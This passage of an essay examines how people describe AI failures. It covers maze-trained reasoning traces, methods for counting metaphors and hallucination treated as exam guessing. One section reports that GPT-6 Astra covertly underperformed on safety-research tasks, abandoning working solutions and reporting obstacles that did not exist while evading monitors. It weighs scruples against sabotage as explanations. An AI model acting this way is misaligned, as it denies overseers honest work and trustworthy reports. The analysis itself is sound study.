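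| Correct steps | 79.9% | 54.0% | 0.0% |
| Steps from other mazes | 83.3% | 52.6% | 11.7% |

Writing out steps helped a lot, even when the steps were for the wrong maze. The third model never produced a valid set of steps for any maze it solved. Performance dropped when the researchers shuffled only some of the examples, then recovered as the shuffling became complete. They conclude that the model benefits from a consistent pattern, not from the meaning of the steps.

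Reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards the model for correct solutions, widened the gap between correct solutions and valid steps. During this training, one model that had been trained on correct steps for cave-like mazes went from solving 56% of them to 89%, but the share of its correct solutions that came with valid steps fell from 81% to 43%. On a grid with no walls between the start and the goal, a model often wrote extremely long workings and still failed. Like Hägele and colleagues' finding about long attempts, this result does not support reading long workings as a sign of careful thought.

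So in this setting the answer can be right when the steps are wrong, and correcting the steps, which is the repair the word "reasoning" suggests, would be wasted effort. Kambhampati and colleagues recommend checking the answer itself, with a separate program where one exists. In an experiment they also report, people saw a model's answers alone, with its steps, or with a summary of the steps. When the steps were shown, people were more likely to accept wrong answers.

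The argument supports the machine view, and in particular McDermott's warning about hopeful names. But a model trained only on mazes has never learned what words mean, so its results can't establish what happens in a system trained on most of the internet. Kambhampati and colleagues cite similar results from larger models on question answering, which weakens this objection. They also limit their claim to what an ordinary reader can conclude from the steps, and allow for research on how the steps help the model.

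A trace can also help predict how a model will behave, even if it isn't a valid argument for the answer that follows. When the OpenAI team rewarded reasoning models for giving bad advice, some of them mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their intermediate text, and these models adopted other personas more often than models rewarded for good advice.

### Less work on safety research

In a case from November 2026, OpenAI's staff had noticed that GPT-6 Astra, then the company's leading model, abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist when it helped with research on AI safety. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report on the company's findings, OpenAI then built pairs of programming tasks that had the same technical content but different names, comments and documentation, so that one task in each pair looked like safety research and the other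 like research on making AI more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety versions and about 16% in the capability versions. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no difference.

The gap has a consistent direction, so in Hägele and colleagues' terms it is bias, and running the tasks again wouldn't remove it. Brittleness wouldn't explain why the loss was associated with moral doubts, although new wording often lowers a model's score. The gap was still 5 percentage points when OpenAI excluded open refusals, and 4.7 when it excluded attempts whose reasoning included a stated intention to hold back secretly. It shrank to 0.75 when OpenAI excluded every attempt whose reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt.

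Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, quotes another result: telling Astra to be careful increased the gap by 50%. Marcus Williams, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, gives the simplest explanation, that the model finds the tasks "sketchy" but doesn't want to refuse openly. His explanation describes a mind, and it is useful for choosing a repair. It suggests that developers should make it easy for the model to object, and that more appeals to caution, which someone who blamed ordinary carelessness would try, will probably backfire.

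A more alarming mental description is that a model might hold back on safety research to protect its own aims or those of its successors. Mowshowitz says researchers had been looking for this kind of sabotage for some time. OpenAI found no evidence that the underperformance was strategic, though it can't exclude motives that never appear in the model's reasoning. Both descriptions predict the same 10% and 16%, but they differ on what should happen when the stakes change. An over-scrupulous model should do better once someone has resolved its doubts, whereas a saboteur should keep underperforming wherever it expects to go unnoticed.

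Kambhampati and colleagues' warning also applies here. In most of the sessions that first worried the staff, Astra's reasoning contained no obvious decision to do less, and the company's monitors didn't flag the behaviour as misalignment. Anyone who treated the reasoning as a full record of the model's motives would have missed the problem, even though passing doubts in it were the best predictor of the problem.

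OpenAI looked for the cause as a company would with a faulty product. The gap grew from almost nothing to 6 points during reinforcement learning. One of the programs that graded the model's work tended to favour quiet underperformance over refusing or doing the job properly, and one set of training examples made invented restrictions more common. OpenAI couldn't show that either was responsible. The company could describe the behaviour rather well in terms of scruples, but it still didn't know which part of the training to change.

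### When the description gets into the training data

Unlike a description of a bridge, a description of AI can change what it describes, because what people write about AI becomes part of the text from which the next models learn. A prediction that AI will deceive its users could therefore come true partly because so many people made it. All of the comparisons above assume that descriptions have no such effect.

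In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Cameron Tice and colleagues trained language models from scratch and varied how much of the training text was about AI systems that behave badly or well. More text about badly behaved AI made the models more misaligned. Adding text about well-behaved AI lowered their misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training as an assistant weakened these effects but did not remove them.

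The wording of training text can affect a model's behavior even when the text isn't about AI. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a 2026 study by Hu and colleagues in which metaphorical language in the training data was enough to cause broad misalignment.

These findings make it harder to judge how well each of the three views predicts failures. Suppose a model trained on decades of stories about scheming machines goes on to scheme. People who expected this were right about the model, but that may be because of the stories rather than anything true of AI in general. The failure is just as dangerous either way. But if the stories caused it, training the model on different text might have prevented it. Someone who thought intelligent machines scheme by nature would have no reason to try that.

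At the same time, the effect is evidence for one version of the mind view, because Marks and colleagues' theory predicts that a system will become more like the AI characters it has read about. A missing permission barrier or a maximum load would not produce this effect.

The effect of a description on a model depends on where it appears in training and what it is attached to, so writing only nice things about AI is too simple a solution. Nobody can yet predict the effect without running the experiment. Dubiński and colleagues describe one in which researchers trained a model on insecure code with the standing instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The instruction reduced misalignment on ordinary questions, presumably because it accounted for the bad code and the model had less to learn about its usual character. Afterwards, though, harmless instructions such as "You are a direct,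 honest assistant" brought some of the misconduct back.

### What a full explanation would take

Much of the disagreement would no longer matter if engineers could trace a failure through the network, number by number, to the training examples behind it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer neural networks, once hoped to do roughly this. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explains why his team at Google DeepMind has moved from this goal to narrower work whose value it can check on current models. One of his reasons is an Anthropic study of whether a Claude model recognises that it is being tested. In that study, adding to or subtracting from the model's internal activity, as OpenAI did with the toxic persona, worked better than more elaborate methods.

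Anthropic increasingly applies its interpretability methods to real models. It has developed techniques that describe a model's inner workings in plain language, making it easier to detect unsafe behaviour and dishonest reasoning.

Researchers still describe these techniques in mental language. Anthropic describes one of them as turning Claude's thoughts into text, and *AI "psychology," with Jack Lindsey* (Lindsey, 2026) presents Lindsey as the leader of the company's "psych team". Kambhampati and colleagues' question about reasoning traces also applies to these translations, since a readable sentence about a model's activity may sound right without matching the computation. Engineers can check such a sentence as they would any other description, by using it to predict what the model will do next and then changing the model to see whether the prediction holds.

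## How researchers find and count metaphors in texts about AI

Researchers have to count mental language in writing about AI to establish how common it is or whether it is spreading, because examples are easy to find but don't show either. They need a rule for which words to include. Almost everyone would call "panicked" a metaphor when it describes a program, but people might disagree about "learned", which hardly anyone notices as a metaphor any more.

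An analyst starts by choosing a collection of texts, or corpus, and a bad choice can determine the result in advance. Someone who collects stories about AI failures by searching for "hallucination" will find a mental metaphor in every one and miss the stories whose reporters wrote "wrong answer". A safer method is to pick a set of incidents first and then collect all the coverage of them.

### Word by word

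Linguists used to rely on their own intuitions about what was metaphorical, which made their studies hard to compare. The Pragglejaz Group (2007), in *MIP*, offered a procedure instead. The group consisted of ten metaphor researchers whose first initials spell its name. Under their procedure, an analyst:

1. reads the whole text;
2. divides it into units, which are mostly single words, though a phrase like "let alone" counts as one;
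3. works out what each unit means in context, and looks for a more basic present-day meaning, which is usually more concrete, more precise, older or closer to the body;
4. marks the unit as metaphorical if the two meanings contrast but a reader can understand the first by comparison with the second.

The group's example was a newspaper sentence about Sonia Gandhi's struggle to convince Indians that she was fit to wear the mantle of a political dynasty. They marked 6 of its 27 units as metaphorical, including "fit". Marking "fit" took some judgement, since the word meant "suitable" centuries before it meant "healthy". They treated health as the basic meaning because people experience it physically.

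A team at the Vrije Universiteit (VU) in Amsterdam later extended the procedure and called the result MIPVU. Steen, Dorst and colleagues (2019), in *MIPVU*, define a basic meaning as concrete, specific and human-oriented, and require it to appear in an ordinary dictionary. Their version also covers explicit comparisons such as "AI is like a child", and words like "it" when they refer back to a metaphor.

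One example involving an AI failure is a news headline quoted in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026): "A.I. Is Getting More Powerful, but Its Hallucinations Are Getting Worse". The headline has 11 units.

| Unit | Meaning here | More basic meaning | Metaphorical? |
|---|---|---|---|
| powerful | able to do more | physically strong | Yes |
| hallucinations | false statements | perceptions of things that aren't there | Yes |
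| getting (twice) | becoming | obtaining an object | Depends on the version |
| worse | more frequent or serious | none that clearly differs | No |
| A.I., is, more, but, its, are | as usual | none that helps | No |

Under the 2007 procedure, a coder could argue that "gets" is metaphorical in "AI gets more powerful" by comparing it with "gets" in "a person gets a coat". MIPVU rules this out because it doesn't let coders compare a linking verb with the same verb in another role. How coders treat "gets", a word that has nothing to do with AI, therefore determines whether 36% or 18% of the headline counts as metaphorical.

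Under MIPVU, the technical use of "hallucination" counts as a metaphor, even if engineers now see the word as simply the technical term. When a word has both a specialised abstract meaning and a general concrete one, the concrete meaning is treated as basic. The technical use would stop counting as a metaphor only if the everyday meaning fell out of use, as happened with "ardent", which once described temperatures as well as feelings.

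Coding single words misses part of the headline's effect. "Worse" is literal by itself, but next to "hallucinations" it suggests a patient who is deteriorating. Some researchers mark whole phrases for this reason. *Metaphor Identification Using Large Language Models* (Fuoli, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a bereaved parent who described being "forcibly thrown into this awful universe". A word-by-word coder would mark "thrown" and "universe" separately, while a phrase-based coder would mark the whole phrase as one metaphor. But phrase-based coders have to agree on where each metaphor begins and ends.

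The phrase "this essay thinks" can treat the essay as a person, or "essay" can stand for its author, in which case the thinking is literal. In MIPVU, Steen and colleagues have coders mark "thinks" as a possible personification so that the metaphorical reading isn't lost. "Grok apologised" was ambiguous in the same way, since "Grok" could mean the chatbot or the company behind it. Readers who took it to mean the company came away with a false belief about xAI. A count of metaphors would record "apologised" without distinguishing these two readings.

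### Sources and agreement

Next, the analyst groups the marked words by source. The headline's two clear metaphors seem to come from physical strength and from a disordered mind, though someone else could file "powerful" under engines and "hallucinations" under illness. In *Metaphor in usage* (Steen, Dorst and colleagues, 2010), the Amsterdam team deliberately stopped before this stage because they wanted reliable data on words first, and because linguists have no complete, agreed list of the comparisons behind the words. A finding that most metaphors in the press describe AI as a mind therefore depends partly on the analyst's categories.

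Analysts check their coding by having several people mark the same text independently. The percentage of words on which they agree can be misleading, because most words aren't metaphorical and coders will agree on many of them by luck. The usual correction is a statistic called kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders each mark 10% of the words in a story as metaphorical. If they chose the words at random, they would agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they agree on 92%, kappa is 0.10 / 0.18, or about 0.56. By one widely held standard, 0.80 is adequate and anything below 0.60 is unreliable.

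When six members of the Pragglejaz Group identified metaphors independently, their agreement scores were about 0.7 on a newspaper article and about 0.6 on a television discussion, even though they were senior researchers who had worked on the procedure together for five years. The Amsterdam team's four coders averaged about 0.85. Several of the Pragglejaz disagreements were about prepositions such as "between", which hardly matter for a study of AI failures, so such a study would do better to report agreement separately for words like "decided" and "learned".

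The Amsterdam team also measured how common metaphor is in ordinary English. Steen and colleagues coded 186,688 units and found that 13.6% were related to metaphor. The figure was 7.7% in conversation, 16.4% in news and 18.5% in academic writing. A rate of one word in six in news stories about AI is therefore normal for news. To show that these stories are unusual, an analyst would have to show that they use different metaphors from other news, or use them for different purposes.

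### Whose interests a wording serves

The last stage is interpretation. In critical metaphor analysis, which the linguist Jonathan Charteris-Black set out in a 2004 book, the analyst asks why speakers chose a metaphor and whom it helps. An AI company would be glad to have a newspaper call its product "more powerful". It would like the second half of the headline less, but even that half attributes the errors to "A.I." and mentions no company. "AI companies' newest models make more false statements" would report much the same finding and make clear whose models they are.

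The newspaper may have chosen "hallucinations" because it is shorter and more vivid, so the choice doesn't show that the newspaper wanted to protect anyone. Comparing a speaker's choices across cases would give better evidence. If a company wrote about "hallucinations" in its own products and "defects" in its competitors', we could reasonably suspect a motive.

In April 2026 LaCroix and colleagues made this kind of suspicion more precise. A word is polysemous if it has several related meanings. LaCroix and colleagues call polysemy strategic when speakers benefit from a word's everyday meaning while keeping a narrow technical definition to fall back on. They call this practice "glosslighting", from "glossary" and "gaslight".

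One of the best examples from LaCroix and colleagues is the 2022 paper by Jason Wei and colleagues that popularised the term "chain of thought". Its title states that the method "elicits reasoning" in language models, but its text leaves open whether a neural network is actually reasoning. Someone who reads only the title will take "reasoning" in its everyday sense, and the paper's defenders can point anyone who objects to the caveat. "Agent" can work similarly. Google has described agents as showing reasoning, planning and memory, while an engineer can describe the same product as a loop of text generation and tool calls. LaCroix and colleagues accept that "agent" has a long and legitimate history in computing, but they object to people switching between its technical and everyday meanings.

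LaCroix and colleagues also connect a change in the vocabulary of failure with a shift from debugging software before release to managing its behaviour afterwards. Developers of older, rule-based programs called unintended behaviour a bug and looked for the mistake in the program's logic. Developers now often call it misalignment. The new word may have made the shift easier to accept. But the technology changed too, and a trained network may have no faulty line of code to find, so the shift could have happened whatever word developers used.

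Their definition of "strategic" requires only that the effect is foreseeable and that institutions reward it, not that anyone intends to mislead. This is realistic, because a researcher can use "reasoning" sincerely and still gain attention from it. But it also makes the charge hard to refute. Computer "memory" also has an everyday meaning and a technical one, yet few people think computers remember the way people do. To show that a term is doing harm, a critic would need evidence that readers took the everyday meaning and believed something false as a result. Wei and colleagues' title and caveat show that both meanings were available, but not what readers concluded.

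### Guessing the missing word

Since coding by hand is so slow, researchers have looked for measures that a computer can apply to hundreds of thousands of texts. Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *AnthroScore*, adapted a method for detecting language that dehumanises people and used it to detect language that humanises things. A program finds a sentence about a system, hides the system's name and has a language model guess the missing word. If the rest of the sentence makes "he" or "she" a likely guess, it is describing the system as one would a person. The score is a natural logarithm:

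A = ln [ P("he" or "she") / P("it") ]

With the name hidden, the invented sentence "The system lied about the backup" becomes "___ lied about the backup". If the model gives "he" and "she" a combined probability of 0.40 and "it" a probability of 0.05, the ratio is 8 and A is about 2.1. For "The system runs on two servers", the probabilities might be 0.02 and 0.40, which gives a ratio of 0.05 and an A of about −3.0. A score of 0 would mean the two kinds of pronoun were equally likely. A text's overall score is the average over its sentences, so a text made up of these two would score about −0.5.

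Most technical writing scores well below zero. In a random sample of sentences, the average was −3.28, or odds of about 27 to 1 in favour of "it". To check the measure, two of the researchers judged 400 sentences without seeing the scores. The sentences they considered anthropomorphic were significantly more likely to have above-average scores.

AnthroScore misses much of what a human coder would catch. The sentence "Hallucinations increased in the latest version" doesn't name a system where the program would check for one, so the program has no word to hide. In the newspaper headline, the program could hide "A.I.", but the later word "its" would make "it" the obvious guess, so the headline would probably score low despite the word "hallucinations". The measure also isn't designed to find mechanical metaphors or comparisons with brittle objects.

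The method can also overcount anthropomorphic language. One of Cheng and colleagues' examples of a high-scoring sentence states that large language models "don't actually think", so a writer who denies that a system has a mind can raise the count. The researchers regard their results as a lower bound because the model that makes the predictions learned from text in which people already talk about things as if they were human, but the high scores for denials suggest some caution about that claim.

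Within those limits, the study found that the average score rose between 2007 and 2023 across about 600,000 abstracts in computer science and statistics. Papers on language models scored higher than others. News headlines about research scored higher than the abstracts but showed no significant rise over time, so the study doesn't support the idea that journalists' language was becoming steadily more anthropomorphic.

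### From 34% to 40%

In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) examined 158,847 computer science abstracts that mentioned a system, network or model. They counted an abstract as anthropomorphic if at least one sentence scored above zero. The share of anthropomorphic abstracts rose from 34% in January 2023 to 40% in December 2024. Among abstracts on language models, it rose from just over 40% to 48%.

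The new rule makes the results easier to understand, but it is sensitive to length because each extra sentence gives a text another chance to count as anthropomorphic. The invented text about the backup averages −0.5 but qualifies because of one sentence. Suppose each sentence about a system has a 5% chance of scoring above zero, whatever the others score. An abstract with eight such sentences would then have a 34% chance of qualifying, and one with ten would have a 40% chance. Two extra sentences per abstract could produce the whole rise without any change in how researchers write about systems.

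That is only an illustration, and the original study is some evidence against it, because its average score had been rising for years and longer texts alone don't raise an average. Still, trends within a collection of papers are more trustworthy than differences in level between collections. Under the same at-least-one-sentence rule, the share of anthropomorphic abstracts in a large archive of computational linguistics papers rose from 5% in 2007 to 11% in 2022. It would be strange if computer science as a whole had reached 34% the following month, especially as the earlier study had found computational linguistics to be the most anthropomorphic of the ten largest fields.

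Within that archive, abstracts on interpretability, ethics and dialogue systems had the highest rates, and those on subjects like syntax had the lowest. Ethics research includes many warnings about treating AI as human, so some of its high rate may come from sentences like the one about models that don't think.

### What Americans compare AI to

Abstracts reveal little about how the public thinks of AI. For *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), researchers asked people directly. They recruited 12,933 Americans online between May 2023 and August 2024, with a different group each month and four months missing, and asked them to complete the sentence "AI is like ___ because ___". After removing answers that looked like ChatGPT's and other unusable ones, they had 11,790 metaphors. A program grouped answers with similar meanings into 50 clusters, which the researchers merged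 by hand into 20. These are nine of them:

| Metaphor | Share of answers | Change over the period |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | 10% | Not significant |
| Brain | 10% | Not significant |
| Search engine | 9% | Fell |
| Assistant | 8% | Rose |
| Robot | 8% | Rose |
| Computer | 7% | Fell |
| Child | 4% | Rose |
| Teacher | 3% | Rose |
| Friend | 2% | Rose |

No single comparison dominates. Tools, search engines and computers together make up about 26% of the answers, and brains, assistants, children, teachers and friends about 27%. None of the 20 groups resembles a brittle object, but this may be because the researchers asked how AI works rather than how it fails. Someone who usually calls AI an assistant might well call it a broken tool after it deletes a file.

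The researchers also scored each answer automatically. Using a version of AnthroScore, they found that the share of human-like metaphors rose by 34% over the period. Warmth, meaning how friendly and caring a metaphor makes AI seem, rose by 41%, while competence fell by 8%. The changes in the table fit the rise in human-like metaphors, since assistants, teachers and friends replaced some of the computers and search engines.

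The warmth figure is less reliable. The program compares the meaning of each answer with lists of warm and cold words and scores it from −1 to 1, so even a small rise, from 0.10 to 0.14, would be an increase of about 40%. It also gave some odd scores, rating "Shoddy thief" as warm and giving a cold rating to an answer that compared AI to a forever friend who can't get up and leave. Errors like these may cancel out over thousands of answers, but only if the program doesn't tend to overrate the warmth of the kinds of metaphor that became more common.

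### Language models as coders

Researchers could also have a language model do the coding itself. Fuoli and colleagues tested ten models on 94 film reviews in which people had already marked every metaphor, with an average kappa of 0.85. They scored each model with a measure called F1, which penalises both missed metaphors and false alarms:

F1 = 2 × words marked by both / (words marked by the model + words marked by people)

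If people marked 20 words and a model marked 18, of which 15 were the same, F1 would be 30 / 38, or 0.79. The best model, GPT-4.1 mini, reached this median score after the researchers trained it further on 80% of the reviews. Without such training, OpenAI's o3 scored 0.73 with instructions alone, 0.74 when the researchers added the full codebook that the human coders had used, and 0.76 when they gave it worked examples with explanations.

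These results are much better than some earlier ones. Fuoli and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 had to find every metaphorical word in single sentences under MIPVU's rules, and its best F1 was only 0.30. Models have improved a lot since then, and the newest would probably beat o3 as well. But metaphors in film reviews, such as "sunken ship of a movie", are fairly easy to spot. Metaphors in texts about AI are harder to identify because they are often also technical terms.

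Most of the disagreements between the best model and the human coders followed regular patterns, many of them in areas that metaphor researchers also find difficult. Regular errors are easier to correct than random ones, but they can distort a trend. If a model always labels "learned" as literal, and writers switch from "the system figured out" to "the system learned", the model's counts will show a decline in metaphor that a human coder wouldn't find. Fuoli and colleagues suggest using models for part of the work, or as an extra coder to test reliability. For texts about AI, human coders should check a sample with many uses of words such as "learned", "decided" and "hallucinated", since a model could score well overall and still mislabel them.

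### Frequency and influence

Even a perfect count wouldn't show how the metaphors affect people. The Pragglejaz Group don't claim that their procedure reflects how ordinary readers recognise metaphors, and Steen and colleagues note that evidence about what goes on in readers' minds has to come from observing people.

The survey of Americans comes closer, because it also asked people how much they trusted AI. Their age, gender, ethnicity and use of AI tools explained 12% of the variation in trust. Adding their metaphors and the automatic scores raised this to 21%. People who called AI a thief, for example, tended to trust it less. But they may have chosen the word because they already distrusted AI, in which case persuading them to call it a tool would not make them trust it more.

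A rare metaphor can also matter more than a common one. Engineers who read in an incident report that an agent "panicked" could look for the wrong repair because of that one word, while thousands of mentions of "machine learning" might not affect them at all.

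## Whether wording changes what developers build and repair

For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

False answers are a good case for finding out whether a description affects a repair, because developers have worked on them for years while other people argued about what to call them. We can compare the repairs each name would lead a developer to make with the repairs developers made.

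### Five names for a false answer

Each of these five descriptions implies a cause, and the cause suggests a repair:

| Name | Cause it implies | Repair it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | A normally reliable sense misfires | Find the fault and treat it |
| Confabulation | Something is missing from memory | Supply the fact, or teach the system to notice the gap |
| Bullshit | Indifference to truth | Check answers from outside, and hold makers and users responsible |
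| Mirage | Ordinary conditions that mislead an observer | Teach people to check what they see |
| Guessing in an exam | Marks for right answers and no cost for wrong ones | Change the marking |

"Hallucination," the usual name for a chatbot's fabrication errors, may come from a field where inventing detail was the goal. In *Just noise in the neurons*, von Csefalvay tentatively traces the word to a 2000 paper by Baker and Kanade on enlarging pictures of faces. A program that enlarges a small picture has to supply pixels the camera never recorded, so a convincing hallucination counted as a success.

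In a 2024 journal article, the philosophers Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater proposed replacing "hallucination" with "bullshit". They explain why in Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*. When Macbeth hallucinates a dagger, his usually reliable eyesight has failed. The philosophers argue that a chatbot is built to produce humanlike text rather than to represent the world, so a false answer isn't a malfunction. They take "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for talk by someone who doesn't care whether it is true, so the term applies to a chatbot even when it gets someone's birthday right.

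That last step makes "bullshit" a poor guide for engineers. A model that was wrong once a year would be bullshitting as much as one that was wrong every minute, so the diagnosis can't help anyone make a model wrong less often. Hicks, Humphries and Slater also say that nothing in the process checks whether the text is true. Kalai and colleagues cite research finding that a model's internal activity carries signals about whether its answer is correct. Developers can use these signals, though they don't show that a model cares about truth, and a developer who was sure they didn't exist wouldn't look for them.

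"Confabulation", which Watson and Hessami borrowed from psychiatry, fits the birthday example fairly well, but the word doesn't settle what to do about it. Ibrahim and Cheng cite Sui and colleagues (2024), who also use the word and argue that confabulations can be valuable, for instance because they contain more of what makes a good story, so in their view there may be nothing to repair.

Anna Mills, a college writing teacher, and Nate Angell, founder of the company Nudgital, chose "mirage" as an alternative to "hallucination" partly for the repair it would suggest. Mirages appear in the desert without anything being broken, and the traveller has to judge what is really there. Mills complained on a podcast by information labs that "hallucination" makes false answers sound like an illness that the right medication could cure. She scored more than 80 alternatives on criteria such as not implying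 that the system has intentions. The pair dropped "data mirage" because people would have looked for the fault in the data.

This is sensible advice for users. In 2023 a lawyer got into trouble because ChatGPT had put invented cases into his legal research, and he would have avoided it by looking them up. But a developer who took the comparison to a desert seriously would leave the model alone, seeing nothing in it to repair.

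Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, reject "hallucination", "confabulation" and "bullshit" even as metaphors, because they think the human mind is the wrong source for explaining a chatbot's mistakes. The exam comparison also involves a human, but it is more useful to a developer than the other three because an exam has a marking scheme, as do the tests on which AI companies compete.

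### The exam account in numbers

Kalai and colleagues use "hallucinate" in their title, but they say early on that the problem differs fundamentally from a human perceptual experience.

The first concerns the long initial training on text. They prove that a model which learns to match its training text well will generally produce some false statements, even if every statement in the text is true. The proof compares writing statements with sorting them. Imagine a pile in which half of the statements are true ones from the training text and half are false ones drawn at random. A model can sort the pile by accepting every statement to which it gives more than a certain probability. If it sorts badly, it must be giving too much probability to false statements or too little to true ones, and either way it will write false ones. Roughly:

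share of false statements written ≥ 2 × share of statements sorted wrongly

The exact version subtracts two corrections, which are small when false statements far outnumber true ones and the model's probabilities are right on the whole. A model that sorts 10% of the pile wrongly can then be expected to write false statements at least about 20% of the time.

Correct birthdays are especially hard to tell from incorrect ones, because nothing else about a person indicates the date. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after training on that text. Such a model has learned what it could from the text, so these errors are not a malfunction.

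A model could still avoid false statements by saying "I don't know", and later training ought to teach it to. The exam comparison explains why this training doesn't go far enough. On most tests, a correct answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A model with a 30% chance of being right can expect 0.3 points from guessing and nothing from abstaining. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, the expected score for guessing is 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8, so abstaining scores higher.

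A tester can choose the penalty to suit the confidence they want. If a model should answer only when its chance of being right, p, is above some threshold t, the penalty should be t/(1 − t). The expected score from answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. A penalty of 1 point corresponds to a threshold of 50%, 3 points to 75% and 9 points to 90%. (The paper prints 2 points for 75%, but its formula gives 3.)

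A penalty for wrong answers can reverse a ranking. Suppose Model A and Model B can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. Model A outputs "I don't know" for the other 40, while Model B guesses all 40 and gets 12 right. On an ordinary test, Model B wins by 72 points to 60, despite giving 28 wrong answers. If each wrong answer loses 3 points, Model A still scores 60 and Model B scores −12.

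Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth could give some. They doubt that another test for hallucination would help much, because developers would go on competing on the others. They want existing tests to penalize wrong answers and to state the penalty in the instructions, so that it is clear how confident a model must be to answer. Some human exams already work this way, including India's engineering entrance exams, and the American SAT used to.

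It is less clear that thinking of models as students created the problem. One of the nine benchmarks is SWE-bench, where a model edits software and a program checks whether the result passes its tests. That looks more like a job than a school exam, yet it also gives no credit for abstaining. All-or-nothing marking is easy to automate, which may explain its popularity better than any metaphor. It may also suit code, where a failed attempt often does little harm.

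### Whether the repairs followed the names

Long before the exam account, developers had begun letting models search for documents before answering. That repair fits "confabulation", because it supplies the missing fact, and "bullshit", because it gives the text some connection to the world. It is harder to derive from "hallucination", the name most of these developers used for the failure.

Kalai and colleagues point out that if a search finds nothing, the marking still rewards a guess, and that some false answers don't come from a missing fact. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 across ten attempts. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its working first, spelled the word and got the correct answer, 1. People call both this miscount and the false birthday hallucinations, though looking things up helps with the birthday and spelling out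 the word helps with the count.

Changes in test scoring have the clearest link to how AI is described. In November 2025, two months after Kalai and colleagues' paper comparing models to exam-takers, the testing firm Artificial Analysis announced a benchmark of 6,000 difficult questions in *AA-Omniscience* (2025). The firm blamed tests that reward right answers without punishing wrong ones. Its benchmark adds a point for a correct answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives zero for abstaining. The firm makes an exception for work such as coding new features, where it thinks attempts that might fail are useful. Kalai and colleagues wanted penalties for wrong answers in that kind of work too.

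Artificial Analysis adopted the exam repair but kept the old name for one of its measures, the "hallucination rate". *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) defines this as wrong answers divided by all responses that weren't correct, including partial answers and refusals. It therefore measures how often a model guesses when it can't answer correctly, rather than how often its answers are false. Model B, which never abstained, would have a rate of 100%, although only 28 of its 100 answers were wrong. Model A would have a rate of 0%, as would a model that refused every question.

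Leading models differed widely on this measure in late 2026. Artificial Analysis reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in late October, both at the setting that allows the most work before answering. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was at 11% and its Gemini 4 Argon at 4% in late October and early November, both at a high setting.

The scoring method also affects which model ranks first. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 got the most questions right, 68%, but its net score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong) was only 46, so it must have answered about 22% wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, which, given its rate of 11%, works out at about 59% right and 5% wrong. Although Argon guessed so rarely, it was outside the top three on net score, so it got fewer than half of the questions right.

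Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all use the word "hallucination", but their models' results have differed widely, which suggests that the name doesn't determine the repair. In November 2025, Anthropic's models had the three lowest hallucination rates, with Claude 4.5 Haiku below 30%, while the rates for GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were more than three times as high. A year later, Google's newest models guessed far less than Anthropic's.

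OpenAI's record also suggests that a good description isn't enough. Three of the four people who wrote the exam paper worked there, yet GPT-5.6 Sol, the predecessor of GPT-6 Astra, still guessed on 92% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). The rate fell to 51% with Astra in September 2026, a year after the paper, while accuracy rose slightly. This fits the exam account, since Astra seems to guess less without having lost knowledge. But changes to the training data could have had the same effect, and the description had been available inside the company all along. The later figure of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't necessarily mean that guessing increased, because Artificial Analysis had by then removed questions that had become too easy.

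Outside pressure to change the marking has been modest. In the June version of its overall index, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave accuracy on this benchmark a weight of 8% and avoiding hallucination 4%. Even these weights are enough to favour honesty on the benchmark itself. If the score for avoiding hallucination is 100% minus the hallucination rate, Model A would earn 8.8 of the 12 available points and Model B about 5.8. But 18% of the index came from GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, which Kalai and colleagues list among the tests that give no credit for "I don't know". The firm has since replaced this version of the index.

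A shared name can also hide a disagreement about what needs repairing. Fortune (2026) compared successive versions of OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra and found that the model's reported hallucination rate had changed from 4.2% to 2% within about three hours. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol went from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate. Artificial Analysis found much higher rates for the same models, 51% and 92%. The two organizations must be measuring different things, so an engineer told to halve the hallucination rate would need to know which measure was meant.

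### Tools and teammates

How developers describe a whole system may matter more than what they call one of its failures. In *To LLM, or Not to LLM*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Flechais (2026) interviewed 33 designers and developers at three large technology companies, each for about an hour, on times when they had used a language model, restricted it or decided against it. The interviewers didn't bring up the distinction between tools and teammates. They found it when they analysed the answers, and 15 of the participants later commented on it.

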